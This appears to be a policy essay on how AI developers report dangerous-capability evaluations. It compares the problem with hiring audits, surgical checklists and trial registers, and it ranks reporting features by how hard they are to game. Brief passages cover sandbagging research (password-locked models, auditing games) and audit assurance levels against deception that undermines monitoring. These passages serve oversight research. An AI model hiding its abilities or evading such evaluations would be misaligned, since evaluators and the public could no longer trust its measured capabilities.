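Employers had a good reason to hide a bad ratio. The fine for not posting an audit could reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a posted ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case that costs much more. An AI developer would face a similar choice if a law required it to publish every capability test but let it decide which tests counted. Process-based rules often leave such decisions to the developer, as STREAM's "when applicable" requirements do.

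Even a posted audit may rest on selected data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law lets auditors exclude some historical data, such as certain time periods, if the employer discloses it. The law also leaves auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. City rules allow an audit to leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The exclusion is statistically sound because small samples give unreliable ratios, but it leaves those groups with no published information.

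The New York State Comptroller's office later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The responsible city agency had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find other cases, but 75 percent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

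The city's and state's reviewers had the same documents, so a lack of disclosure does not explain the difference. The city's reviewers had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This would give it evidence that employers cannot provide by posting better documents.

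### Surgical checklists on paper and in the operating room

Medicine allows a more direct comparison because an observer can watch what happens in the operating room. The World Health Organization published a surgical safety checklist in 2008. Staff pause at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the procedure and the incision site.

*Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany* describes an early study, published by Haynes and colleagues in 2009, in which the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent at eight hospitals around the world after they introduced the checklist. This before-and-after study had no comparison group of similar hospitals that didn't use the checklist, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the drop.

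*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared records with practice at a children's hospital. Staff had recorded the checklist as completed, but observers found that they carried out only about 4 of its 13 items in a typical operation. The paper attributed the gap to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. In Colorado, hospitals reported that checklists were standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested otherwise. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) followed up with 854 direct observations at ten hospitals and found that compliance was poor and varied between surgical specialties. The observers belonged to the hospitals' own teams, so they might have been expected to overstate compliance.

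Ontario provided a much larger test when it made checklists mandatory. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), by David Urbach and colleagues, compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

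If the checklist had cut deaths in Ontario by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.38 percent, which the study clearly rules out. A smaller benefit is still possible, because the data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. None of the 101 hospitals had a statistically significant fall in deaths, but this means little, because an average hospital would have had only about eight deaths in three months. The study measured outcomes, not what staff did in the operating room, so it cannot show whether the checklist failed or staff did not use it properly.

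Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, favored the second explanation. In an editorial published with the study, he doubted that hospitals had achieved the full compliance they reported, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Levy and colleagues' results make his doubt reasonable. But supporters could use his explanation to excuse any disappointing result by saying that people did not use the checklist properly. To test his explanation, researchers would have to observe operations and record outcomes at the same hospitals.

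*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 other studies of the checklist, and their results are also mixed. In an American study of 6,935 operations, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, but the overall death rate did not improve. The researchers compared infection rates for seven kinds of surgery, and only the colorectal result was significant. A hospital that publicized only that result would have made the checklist look far more successful than it was.

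### A reporting checklist that nobody checked

The best evidence on reporting requirements comes from a randomized trial in animal research. Scientists often don't report whether they assigned animals to groups at random or judged the results without knowing which animals had received the treatment. The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a paper on animal experiments should contain.

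Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether making authors fill in an ARRIVE checklist would improve their papers. They randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE to either normal handling or a request for a completed checklist that gave the page where the manuscript covered each item. The journal told authors their paper could not advance without the checklist, but after two requests it let the paper through anyway, and no editor compared a checklist with its manuscript. Authors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial.

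The journal accepted 672 of the papers. Trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one twice. No paper met all the guidelines. The median paper met 36.8 percent of the applicable items in the control group and 39.5 percent in the checklist group, although about nine in ten authors in the checklist group had returned a completed form. The journal's staff took a median of nine days over papers in the checklist group, compared with six in the control group.

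Only one of the 38 items improved significantly, with the share of papers that described how the animals were kept, such as their food, lighting and temperature, rising from 52 to 74 percent. Blinded assessment of results hardly changed, at 18.8 and 19.2 percent. More papers reported whether the researchers had assigned animals at random (41.5 percent against 29.1), but Hair and colleagues did not plan that comparison in advance or test it for significance.

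The trial measured what the papers reported, not how well the scientists had done the experiments. Its main measure was also very strict, since a paper failed if it omitted a single item. The results for individual items are more useful and nearly as discouraging. The AI equivalent would be a regulator that collects a completed STREAM checklist with every model report and files it without reading it.

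### Why some checklists changed practice

Timing probably explains which item improved in the trial. Authors who have finished an experiment can still look up the temperature of the animal house and add it to the paper, but they can't go back and blind themselves to which animals received the drug. A checklist first used at submission can improve the description of the research but not the research itself. Similarly, a developer that first sees a reporting standard while writing its model report can add the number of attempts per question, but may have no time to run more. If the standard is to affect the testing, staff need to use it when they plan the tests, and someone needs to see the plan.

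Whether anyone checks the answers also matters. Ten Nature journals required authors to complete a different checklist at first revision, and reporting improved significantly compared with other journals. Hair and colleagues cite this result and earlier evidence that checking compliance during peer review improves reporting. The Nature comparison was not randomized, and the checklists and journals differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than the PLOS ONE trial. Still, the PLOS ONE authors faced no consequences for filling in the form carelessly, and New York's employers were in much the same position while the city was missing nearly all the problems in their audits.

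A checker also needs questions with clear answers. In the PLOS ONE trial, even trained assessors agreed no better than chance on whether a paper stated its unit of analysis. Hair and colleagues suggest that guidelines have fewer items, starting with those that matter most, and that guideline developers test whether different assessors give the same answers.

In hospitals, the main difference was how staff adopted the checklist. ECRI (2014), a patient safety organization, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30 to 96 percent of operations over two years. Staff helped adapt the checklist, which clarified the definitions and standardized the procedure. At first, everyone had expected the surgeon to lead the checklist, but nobody had assigned the surgeon that job. Jin and colleagues found the same defect in ASB 018, which often requires that something be done in a study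 without naming the person responsible.

ECRI's figures measure adherence, which need not mean better results for patients. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that the eight hospitals in the 2009 study improved even though staff did not complete every item, and notes a debate over whether the checklist itself or the accompanying change in culture saved lives. If it was the culture, a hospital could record every item as complete and gain nothing, while another could skip a few items but gain a lot by getting its nurses and surgeons talking. A regulator that scored only the forms would rank the first hospital higher.

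## Reporting features that expose weak testing and missing results

The checklists that changed little in journals and hospitals required things people could supply without doing better work. The writers of a reporting rule for AI tests can check for this weakness beforehand by comparing what a careful developer and a careless one would have to report if both told the truth. If the rule requires the number of test questions, both report 200, and the reader learns nothing about effort. If it requires the model's score with ten times the token limit, the careless developer has to run the test again, admit that it didn't, or lie. A developer can lie under any rule, but that is fraud rather than documentation theater, and its own staff can expose it.

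### How three model reports scored against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, scores the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. The reports predate the standard, so the developers could not have written them to satisfy it. Two of the researchers independently scored most of the evaluations, the group settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

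Taking the best of the three reports on each criterion, 16 of 23 criteria were met at least partly, and 8 of those in full. Individual evaluations did worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best evaluation in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

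None of the reports met the other seven criteria, which include a sample question, full details of elicitation and concrete falsification conditions. A weak tester would have good reason to leave these out. A sample question, for example, can reveal that a test is too easy or irrelevant. Anthropic described one private 33-question test as covering biological weapons and specific steps toward making one, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. Developers may also have had innocent reasons. Reed and colleagues suggest that they may have feared helping attackers or leaking questions into training data, but point out that a company can publish one question with the sensitive parts removed.

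Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison is loose because the expert score on the virology test came from a harder version. Still, a reader of Google's report would not have known that the model was near expert level, although including the expert scores would have taken almost no effort.

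All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they looked at only three reports from a few months of 2025. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for newer models. The closest recent measurement is in *Evaluation Cards*, which covers about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and a third party had both reported results, the third parties filled in these settings 16.6 percent of the time and the developers never did. Most of the benchmarks have no connection to dangerous capabilities, and a developer may have published settings that never reached the database.

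### Statements of effort

A statement of effort gives the staff time, tokens and attempts that went into a test. A developer that spent an afternoon on a biology test would have to publish that fact or spend longer. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues ask for token and time limits. They mention time spent only in connection with getting around safeguards, but in their sample text for developers, a fictional company reports that six researchers worked on elicitation for eight weeks, specialists spent 120 hours on adversarial prompts, and outside experts gave 40 hours of advice.

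Such a statement can still mislead if it adds up the hours for all the company's tests. Six researchers working for eight weeks is roughly 1,900 hours, but one biology test might have received ten of them. A company could also count the hours of engineers who built its testing software. The rule should require companies to report the hours spent on each test, and to separate the time spent trying to raise the score from the time spent running the questions. Token and attempt counts are harder to inflate because the software logs them.

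Recording the resources that testers had, such as model access, computing power or time, takes little effort if staff keep records as they go, but it is harder afterward. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people who work on AI evaluation, one of whom said that time and other resources are often difficult to measure in a chaotic situation. The paper also scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, and only 7 specified the testers' resources.

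Some evaluators now publish details of their access to the model. SecureBio, which tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reported that it had access from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological content filter off. If the scores had been low, readers would have known that they came from about a week of work. The model instead beat all the expert human scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets, and a short testing period is much less reason to doubt a high score.

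The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) already sets companies' disclosures side by side, including the sandbox and terminal that Anthropic's model used in hacking tests. If developers also published the hours and tokens used for each test, a company that used a tenth as much as its competitors would stand out.

### Varied conditions and effort curves

Reporting results under several conditions shows how much a score depends on the testers' choices. If a model scores 41 percent without a search tool and 60 percent with one, readers can see that the lower score is due to the setup. Developers have published some such comparisons, including OpenAI's results for o1 with and without safeguards.

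A developer could easily game the requirement by varying things that don't matter, such as trying five wordings of the same prompt, getting nearly the same score each time, and presenting the result as robust. McCaslin and colleagues partly anticipated this by asking for major variations that bear on safety and writing that changes in sampling are usually not enough. But the developer still chooses the variations. A standard could require every developer to try a few specific ones, such as testing with and without tools, with and without safeguards, and with a tenfold larger budget, unless they make no sense for the test.

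Each variation should also change only one thing. In the sample text from McCaslin and colleagues, extra scaffolding accounts for about 5 points of the invented model's 16-point gain. The other 11 appear when the company simultaneously raises the computing limit and takes the best of five attempts, so readers can't tell which change produced them.

An effort curve extends the same idea by plotting the score against the token limit. Suppose the company with the 41 percent biology score reran its test with two, four, eight and sixteen times the token limit and got 47, 52, 56 and 59 percent. The professional biologists scored 58 percent, so the company could no longer call its model worse than they were. The score was still rising at the largest limit, so even 59 percent would underestimate the model's ability. Scores of 43, 44, 44 and 44 percent would have been much better support for the original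 conclusion that the model was worse than the biologists.

This feature is hard to satisfy with weak testing because the extra computing falls mainly on weak testers. Running a test at every doubling up to a limit of sixteen units takes 31 units of computing (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), slightly less than twice what the largest run uses. A company that already tests at sixteen units needs less than double its current computing, while one that tests at one unit needs 31 times as much or else publishes a curve that is clearly still rising. If the software records when the model first solves each task, one long run may give the whole curve with almost no extra computing, as long as the model does not behave differently under a shorter limit.

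A curve can look flat because random variation hides a slow rise. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 40 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so two neighboring points on the curve may look level when the true score is still rising. Covering a tenfold range of budgets mostly solves this problem. In AISI's example, a model gains about 5.4 points per doubling of the budget, so a tenfold increase adds about 18 points, which would normally be visible on a test of that size.

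The other, more serious problem is that a flat curve shows only that more of one kind of effort no longer helps. A model without a search tool may level off at 44 percent however many tokens it gets, while the same model with the tool would reach 60 percent. The developer should therefore plot the curve for the strongest setup it found when it varied the conditions. AISI has published curves like this for hacking tasks, and nothing in them would help an attacker.

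### Outside scores and practice models

Standards could also require developers to report the best score that anyone outside the company has obtained on the same test, for the same model or a weaker one, and to explain any gap. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had to include METR's 0.51 for the previous model alongside Anthropic's own 0.21. The rule would be easy to follow and hard to evade because the outside score is already public.

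In *Evaluation Cards*, about half of the results that more than one organization had reported differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold. Differences in setup cause many such gaps, so a gap does not prove that the developer tested badly. The feature requires the developer to explain the gap, and a developer with a good reason can give it in a sentence.

The main weakness of checking a developer's results against outside scores is that most tests have none. In *Evaluation Cards*, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. A developer can also avoid comparison by using private tests or by altering a public test until the scores no longer correspond. Sometimes the alteration improves the test, as when OpenAI made a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols open-ended. A developer that alters a test could also run the original version on the same model,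 so that its results can still be compared with other people's.

When no outside score exists, a developer can check its own testing team. One group trains a practice model to hide an ability, and the testing team tries to bring it out without knowing how the group hid it. The group knows how well the model can perform, so the share of the ability the team recovers measures the team's skill. Kaur's positive control instead checks whether the test itself flags a dangerous model.

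Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, reports that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to fully recover a hidden ability. This method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than the people who would demonstrate it, and this limit matters more as models improve.

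A developer can pass this check by using a practice model whose hidden ability is easy to uncover. As *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains, success then reflects a weak model rather than a strong method. An outside group should therefore build the practice model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise that mixes such models with ordinary ones, so a team can't do well by suspecting all of them. The check takes a lot of work the first time, but a developer could reuse the results for several releases if the team and its methods stayed the same. The published examples are research projects, but a model report would need to state only who built the practice model and how much of the hidden ability the testers recovered.

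### Conditions fixed in advance

The features so far concern results that the developer chooses to publish. A standard can also require developers to write down their thresholds and falsification conditions before testing, which makes it harder to drop an unfavorable result or decide afterward that it was unimportant. In the sample text from McCaslin and colleagues, a company told the British and American AI institutes in December what would put its model in a higher risk category. Any three of five findings would be enough, and one of the five was scoring above the expert average on two or more benchmarks.

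A developer can file a rule that even a dangerous model would rarely trigger. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of producing each of five findings, independently. A rule that requires at least three findings would catch the model half the time, but a rule that requires all five would catch it only about 3 percent of the time. The two rules look equally scientific on paper. The developer could show how they differ by running the tests on a reference model known to be dangerous and reporting whether it met each rule's conditions.

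A company can also evade a threshold by running informal trials first and then filing one just above the score it saw. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to specify the model, the settings and the full text of every prompt before they collect data. That would be too strict for elicitation, because testers are supposed to improve the prompts as they go. It would make more sense to fix the tests, the thresholds and a minimum effort in advance, and leave the prompts open until the final run.

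Filing conditions takes little time, but developers can object that they often judge risk from all the evidence together, and that a rigid rule could force an unreasonable conclusion if one test turns out to be faulty. Reed and colleagues accept that this approach can be reasonable, but they ask for an indicative set of results that would have raised the risk level, which the developer may revise publicly as it learns more. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally, but neither company explained in its spring 2025 report how the evidence would have combined to change the conclusion. AI research has no strong habit of filing such conditions either. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), its publishing venues did not require preregistration at the time.

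### What clinical trial registers achieved

A register goes further than a filed threshold because it lists every test that the developer starts. In medicine, ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and since 2005 the leading journals have had a policy of considering only trials registered beforehand. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, American law requires the organizers of certain trials to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within 12 months of finishing the main data collection. A register entry names the primary outcome, the main result the trial is designed to measure, so readers can compare that outcome with the one in the published article.

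Published outcomes often differ from registered ones. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 89 articles, nearly all about medical research. It estimates that 29 to 37 percent of studies had at least one mismatch in a primary outcome, and 50 to 75 percent had one in a secondary outcome. The articles' estimates varied widely, and many articles did not record whether researchers had openly explained the change, so the totals may include changes that were disclosed. An earlier review, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reports a similar median of 31 percent for primary outcomes. In a more recent check of 285 trials on digestive and liver disease, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major mismatch in 26.7 percent.

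Researchers also weaken the register by filing late or vague entries. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examines 559 published trials. Researchers registered 92 of them only after completing the study, and 74 with a missing or unclear primary outcome. Of the 389 trials with clear, timely entries, 130 changed at least one primary outcome, most often by leaving out a registered one or failing to label it as primary. That left 259 of the 559, or 46 percent, with a clear, timely entry that matched the publication. Pressure makes this worse. In the early COVID-19 studies covered by *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, only 44 percent of registered primary outcomes were completely defined. Of 102 that could be compared with a publication, 45 did not match, and none of the study authors justified the change.

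Many results never appear in the register. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* covers 300 trials of approved drugs that should have posted results within a year of finishing. Only 27 met that deadline, and 204 (68 percent) had posted results by July 2018. The other 96 had posted nothing, although half of them had finished about three years earlier or more. A 2016 rule made fines possible, but trials continued to post late or not at all, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. The law also doesn't cover most of the register's more than 500,000 studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

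Giving someone the information is not always enough. In one experiment, medical journals sent peer reviewers details of a study's registration, but the number of mismatches between registration and paper did not measurably fall.

Registers are still useful. People can count the 96 missing results and the 130 changed outcomes only because the register exists. Nobody outside the companies can produce equivalent figures for dangerous capability evaluations, because outsiders don't know how many tests the companies started.

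### A register for capability tests

A register would let readers infer more from a missing result. Suppose the developer with five tests registers all of them but publishes only four results, all clean. A reader who assumes that the fifth raised a flag would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 25 percent, compared with 2 percent if all five were clean. The developer would then have a strong reason to publish the fifth result if it was clean. But readers can make this assumption only if results are rarely missing for innocent reasons. If a third of all entries stay empty, as in the drug trials, readers can infer much less from a blank.

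AI testing has a natural deadline that medicine lacks: the model's release. A standard can require a result, or a stated reason for its absence, for every registered test before then. It should not copy medicine's 21-day grace period for registering trials, which is longer than some entire rounds of AI testing. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week, so a developer with three weeks to register could see all the results of such a round before deciding which tests to list.

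The obvious ways for a developer to cheat are to write vague entries and to call runs exploratory. Both become harder if the testing software automatically creates an entry when a run on a listed set of questions begins, and sends a copy to someone outside the company. This would produce many entries for failed starts and small trials, but the developer could group them under one heading as long as the count stayed visible. Most of the work would be setting up the software and agreeing on what counts as a run.

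No AI developer appears to publish such a register. The closest is *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a common format and community collection for evaluation results. It makes published scores easier to compare and records the context needed to interpret them. But it cannot show which results are missing, because contributors add results after the fact and nobody has to list a test that went badly.

### Change logs

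A register covers one model at a time, so readers have to compare a new report with the last one themselves to see whether a test is missing or a threshold has changed. A change log would list these differences for them.

The best evidence on change logs comes from safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every available version of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, and checked whether the developer's own account of each revision identified the important changes. The accounts did not fully identify 64 percent of these changes, mentioning about half of that group in general terms and leaving out the rest. Three-quarters of the important changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the accounts did not fully identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

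Companies may prefer to announce good news, which would explain that difference, or the people who write the summaries may simply miss things. Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and individually reviewed about a third of the codes. No other person coded the documents independently, and Anthropic is one of the twelve companies, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

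Narrative announcements and lists of changes were about equally bad at reporting what had changed, but the more separate changes a company listed, the less it left out. A redline, a copy of the document with every alteration marked, leaves out nothing. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five important changes among 61 commitments. Anthropic has published a redline with each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

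Any word processor can make a redline with almost no effort. An important change can still get lost among hundreds of trivial ones, so a short list of the important changes is also useful. A company can avoid producing a redline by editing a document without calling it a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had changed a framework's text but kept the same address or version label.

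For model reports, the log should list each test the developer has added, dropped or altered since the previous model, every threshold it has moved, and why. Anthropic would have had to explain why RE-Bench disappeared from its tests of AI research ability. Developers sometimes do this unprompted. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it had introduced a harder set of tests for disallowed content because the earlier ones had become relatively saturated. Those tests concern ordinary content rules, but developers could explain a change to a hacking test just as easily.

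### Disagreement, time and secret details

In their sample text, McCaslin and colleagues describe a safety team in which three of eight members disputed the company's risk rating. An outside panel then backed the rating by two votes to one, and the company's leaders heard both sides before deciding. Reporting such disagreement would help readers, because people who saw the evidence and objected often know where it is weak.

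A careless developer can satisfy a requirement to report internal disagreement by writing "no notable disagreements arose", and that sentence may be true because nobody dared to object. Publishing dissent might also make staff less frank. Letting dissenters write their own anonymous paragraph, collected by someone outside the management chain, would help, but silence would still be weak evidence that everyone agreed.

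A developer can also report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. This is easy to report, and a company that allowed only two days has to disclose that or delay the release. But a long interval does not show that anyone used it, and the company can choose which date to count from. In the sample text, testing ended on 23 December and the model came out on 25 January, but the evaluation team had only the first two weeks of January to discuss the results. The developer could still truthfully report "about a month". Dates for the final test run, the team's recommendation and the release decision would be more informative than a single number of days.

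Attestation by an independent party makes it harder for a developer to hide a weak prompt among details that it has good reason to keep secret. But the developer may still pick an undemanding signatory or show it only part of the material, and a statement like "we reviewed the evaluation details" could mean almost anything. The signatory should state what it saw, what it asked for and didn't get, and whether it thinks a better team could have raised the score. It should also confirm how many results the developer withheld.

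### Audit cards and declared assumptions

Two proposals would have developers and auditors explain the circumstances of a test as well as its settings. Audit cards, proposed by Staufer and colleagues, cover who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations on each point.

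Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports out of 2 on each of these six subjects. The reports did best on what the testers evaluated, averaging 1.25, and how they did it, averaging 1.15. The reports averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies from the time, only 8 called for disclosing the last of these, and only 2 called for disclosing access and resources.

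An audit card helps readers judge whether the testers could have found a problem and were free to report it. A company that hired a friendly auditor would have to disclose the payment, which makes the item somewhat harder to satisfy with a bad audit than with a good one. But the grading rewards candor rather than quality, so an auditor that explained why nobody had reviewed its work would still get full marks for review. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily verify the disclosures and that filling in a card takes time that smaller evaluators may not have.

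*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers list the assumptions behind their safety claims and defend each one. A developer that infers from low scores that a model is safe assumes that it has considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the test would also fail at the real task, and that its testers got the model to perform near its full ability. Outside experts would review the defense, and development would stop if they found it inadequate.

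A careless developer can easily write "we assume that elicitation was adequate," so the proposal depends entirely on the review and on what happens after an unfavorable one. An expert could accept the assumption if the developer provided a flat effort curve and a good recovery rate on a practice model, and reject it if the developer provided only assurances. Declared assumptions are therefore most useful for showing where evidence is needed.

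The proposal could be extremely disruptive if regulators took it literally. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify adequate elicitation when the danger is misuse by people, provided that testers get much better access to the model than the public does. For models that might act dangerously on their own, they currently see no clear way to justify it. A strict regulator would then have to halt development, which is what Barnett and Thiergart intend for high-risk systems. A less strict one would be under pressure to accept weak justifications, and the list could become the kind of formality it was meant to prevent.

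### Whether every new item becomes another box

Companies adapt to whatever a standard requires, so they could soon use templates and consultants to satisfy each of these reporting features. The PLOS ONE trial supports this concern, since most authors filled in the checklist but the papers barely improved. The concern is justified for items that a careless developer can complete truthfully without extra work. Adding such items lengthens a standard and may make it worse, because staff spend time on writing that they could spend testing the model.

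The concern about documentation theater is much weaker for an effort curve. A company that produces the curve only to satisfy a regulator still has to run the model at sixteen times the old limit, and its motives don't affect the score. Reporting the best outside score is similar, because somebody else has already done the work. In both cases, a company that only wants to comply still provides the evidence the rule was meant to obtain.

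A standard's scoring can undermine even good items. If a regulator added up STREAM's points, a report could lack full elicitation details, falsification conditions and varied conditions and still earn 20 out of 23. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report without full marks on every criterion does not give outsiders enough information, but most readers will look at the total. A shorter standard, made up mainly of items that weak testers find hard to satisfy, would make it harder to earn a high score despite such gaps and would be quicker to check.

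The objection still has some force. A developer could report an impressive curve for a test made of textbook questions, and every feature meant to reveal effort would look excellent even though the test measured the wrong thing. A sample question would help an expert notice this. None of these features can replace an expert reader, and the developer has to expect that one will check.

The table ranks the features by how hard they are to satisfy with weak or selective testing, hardest first. The order is a judgment, since nobody has tested these features against one another.

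| Feature | Resistance | Cost to a developer | Easiest way around it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curve of score against effort | High | Less than double the computing for a thorough tester, far more for a weak one | Leave out a tool that matters |
| Recovering an ability hidden in a practice model | High if outsiders build the model | High at first, lower if reused | Use an easy practice model |
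| Register of every test started | High with automatic entries and a deadline, otherwise moderate | Moderate to set up, then low | Call the run exploratory |
| Best outside score | High where one exists | Very low | Use private or altered tests |
| Thresholds and falsification conditions fixed in advance | Moderate to high | Low | File a condition that no model would meet |
| Results under varied conditions | Moderate to high if the standard names the conditions | Moderate | Vary things that don't matter |
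| Change log with a redline | Moderate | Very low | Replace the document without a new version number |
| Statement of effort | Moderate | Low | Pool the hours for all tests |
| Attestation for secret details | Depends on the signatory | Low to moderate | Choose an undemanding signatory |
| Audit card | Low to moderate | Low, but a burden for small evaluators | Disclose the weakness and carry on |
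| Time allowed for interpretation | Low to moderate | Very low | Count days on which nobody worked |
| Declared assumptions | Low without outside review | Low to write, possibly very high to justify | Repeat standard phrases |
| Recorded disagreement | Low | Low, with some risk to frankness | Discourage people from objecting |

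## Outside auditors and embedded assessors

Even under a good reporting standard, the developer writes the report and chooses what goes into it, but an outside auditor can look at the evidence behind it. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside review can add.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because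 of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

A grader with a checklist would probably have missed all of this, because Anthropic had reported a survey and its results. METR published its review of the original report alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. Without the first review, readers would have seen only the corrected version.

A second case is closer to documentation theater. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a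 factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion both times. The reviews therefore don't show what would happen if an outsider's finding threatened a release.

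### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how far readers can rely on an audit and what they still have to take on trust. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of auditing.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they would miss | Rough cost |
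| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with several versions of one system and a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with safeguards removed, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy testing, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
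| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

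Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

Suppose these auditors visited the invented company with the 41 percent biology score. An AAL-1 auditor would run its own tests for a few weeks, probably with a search tool and several attempts, and could easily get a much higher score. But it would largely trust the company's account of its own testing, so it would probably never hear about the omitted second test. An AAL-2 auditor would read logs and interview the staff who ran the tests, so it would have a good chance of finding the omitted test.

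AAL-2 auditors also rerun some of the company's own tests to confirm that staff conducted them as described. If they reran the 200 questions with the company's settings, they would get about 41 percent again. They could then write that they had "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", a phrase from Brundage and colleagues' example conclusion for this level. This would be true, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that the model is weak. Rerunning a test shows whether the company reported it honestly, but the auditor has to try to raise the score to find out whether the test was any good. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and elicitation methods instead of validating the company's, so the audit summary should state which the auditor did.

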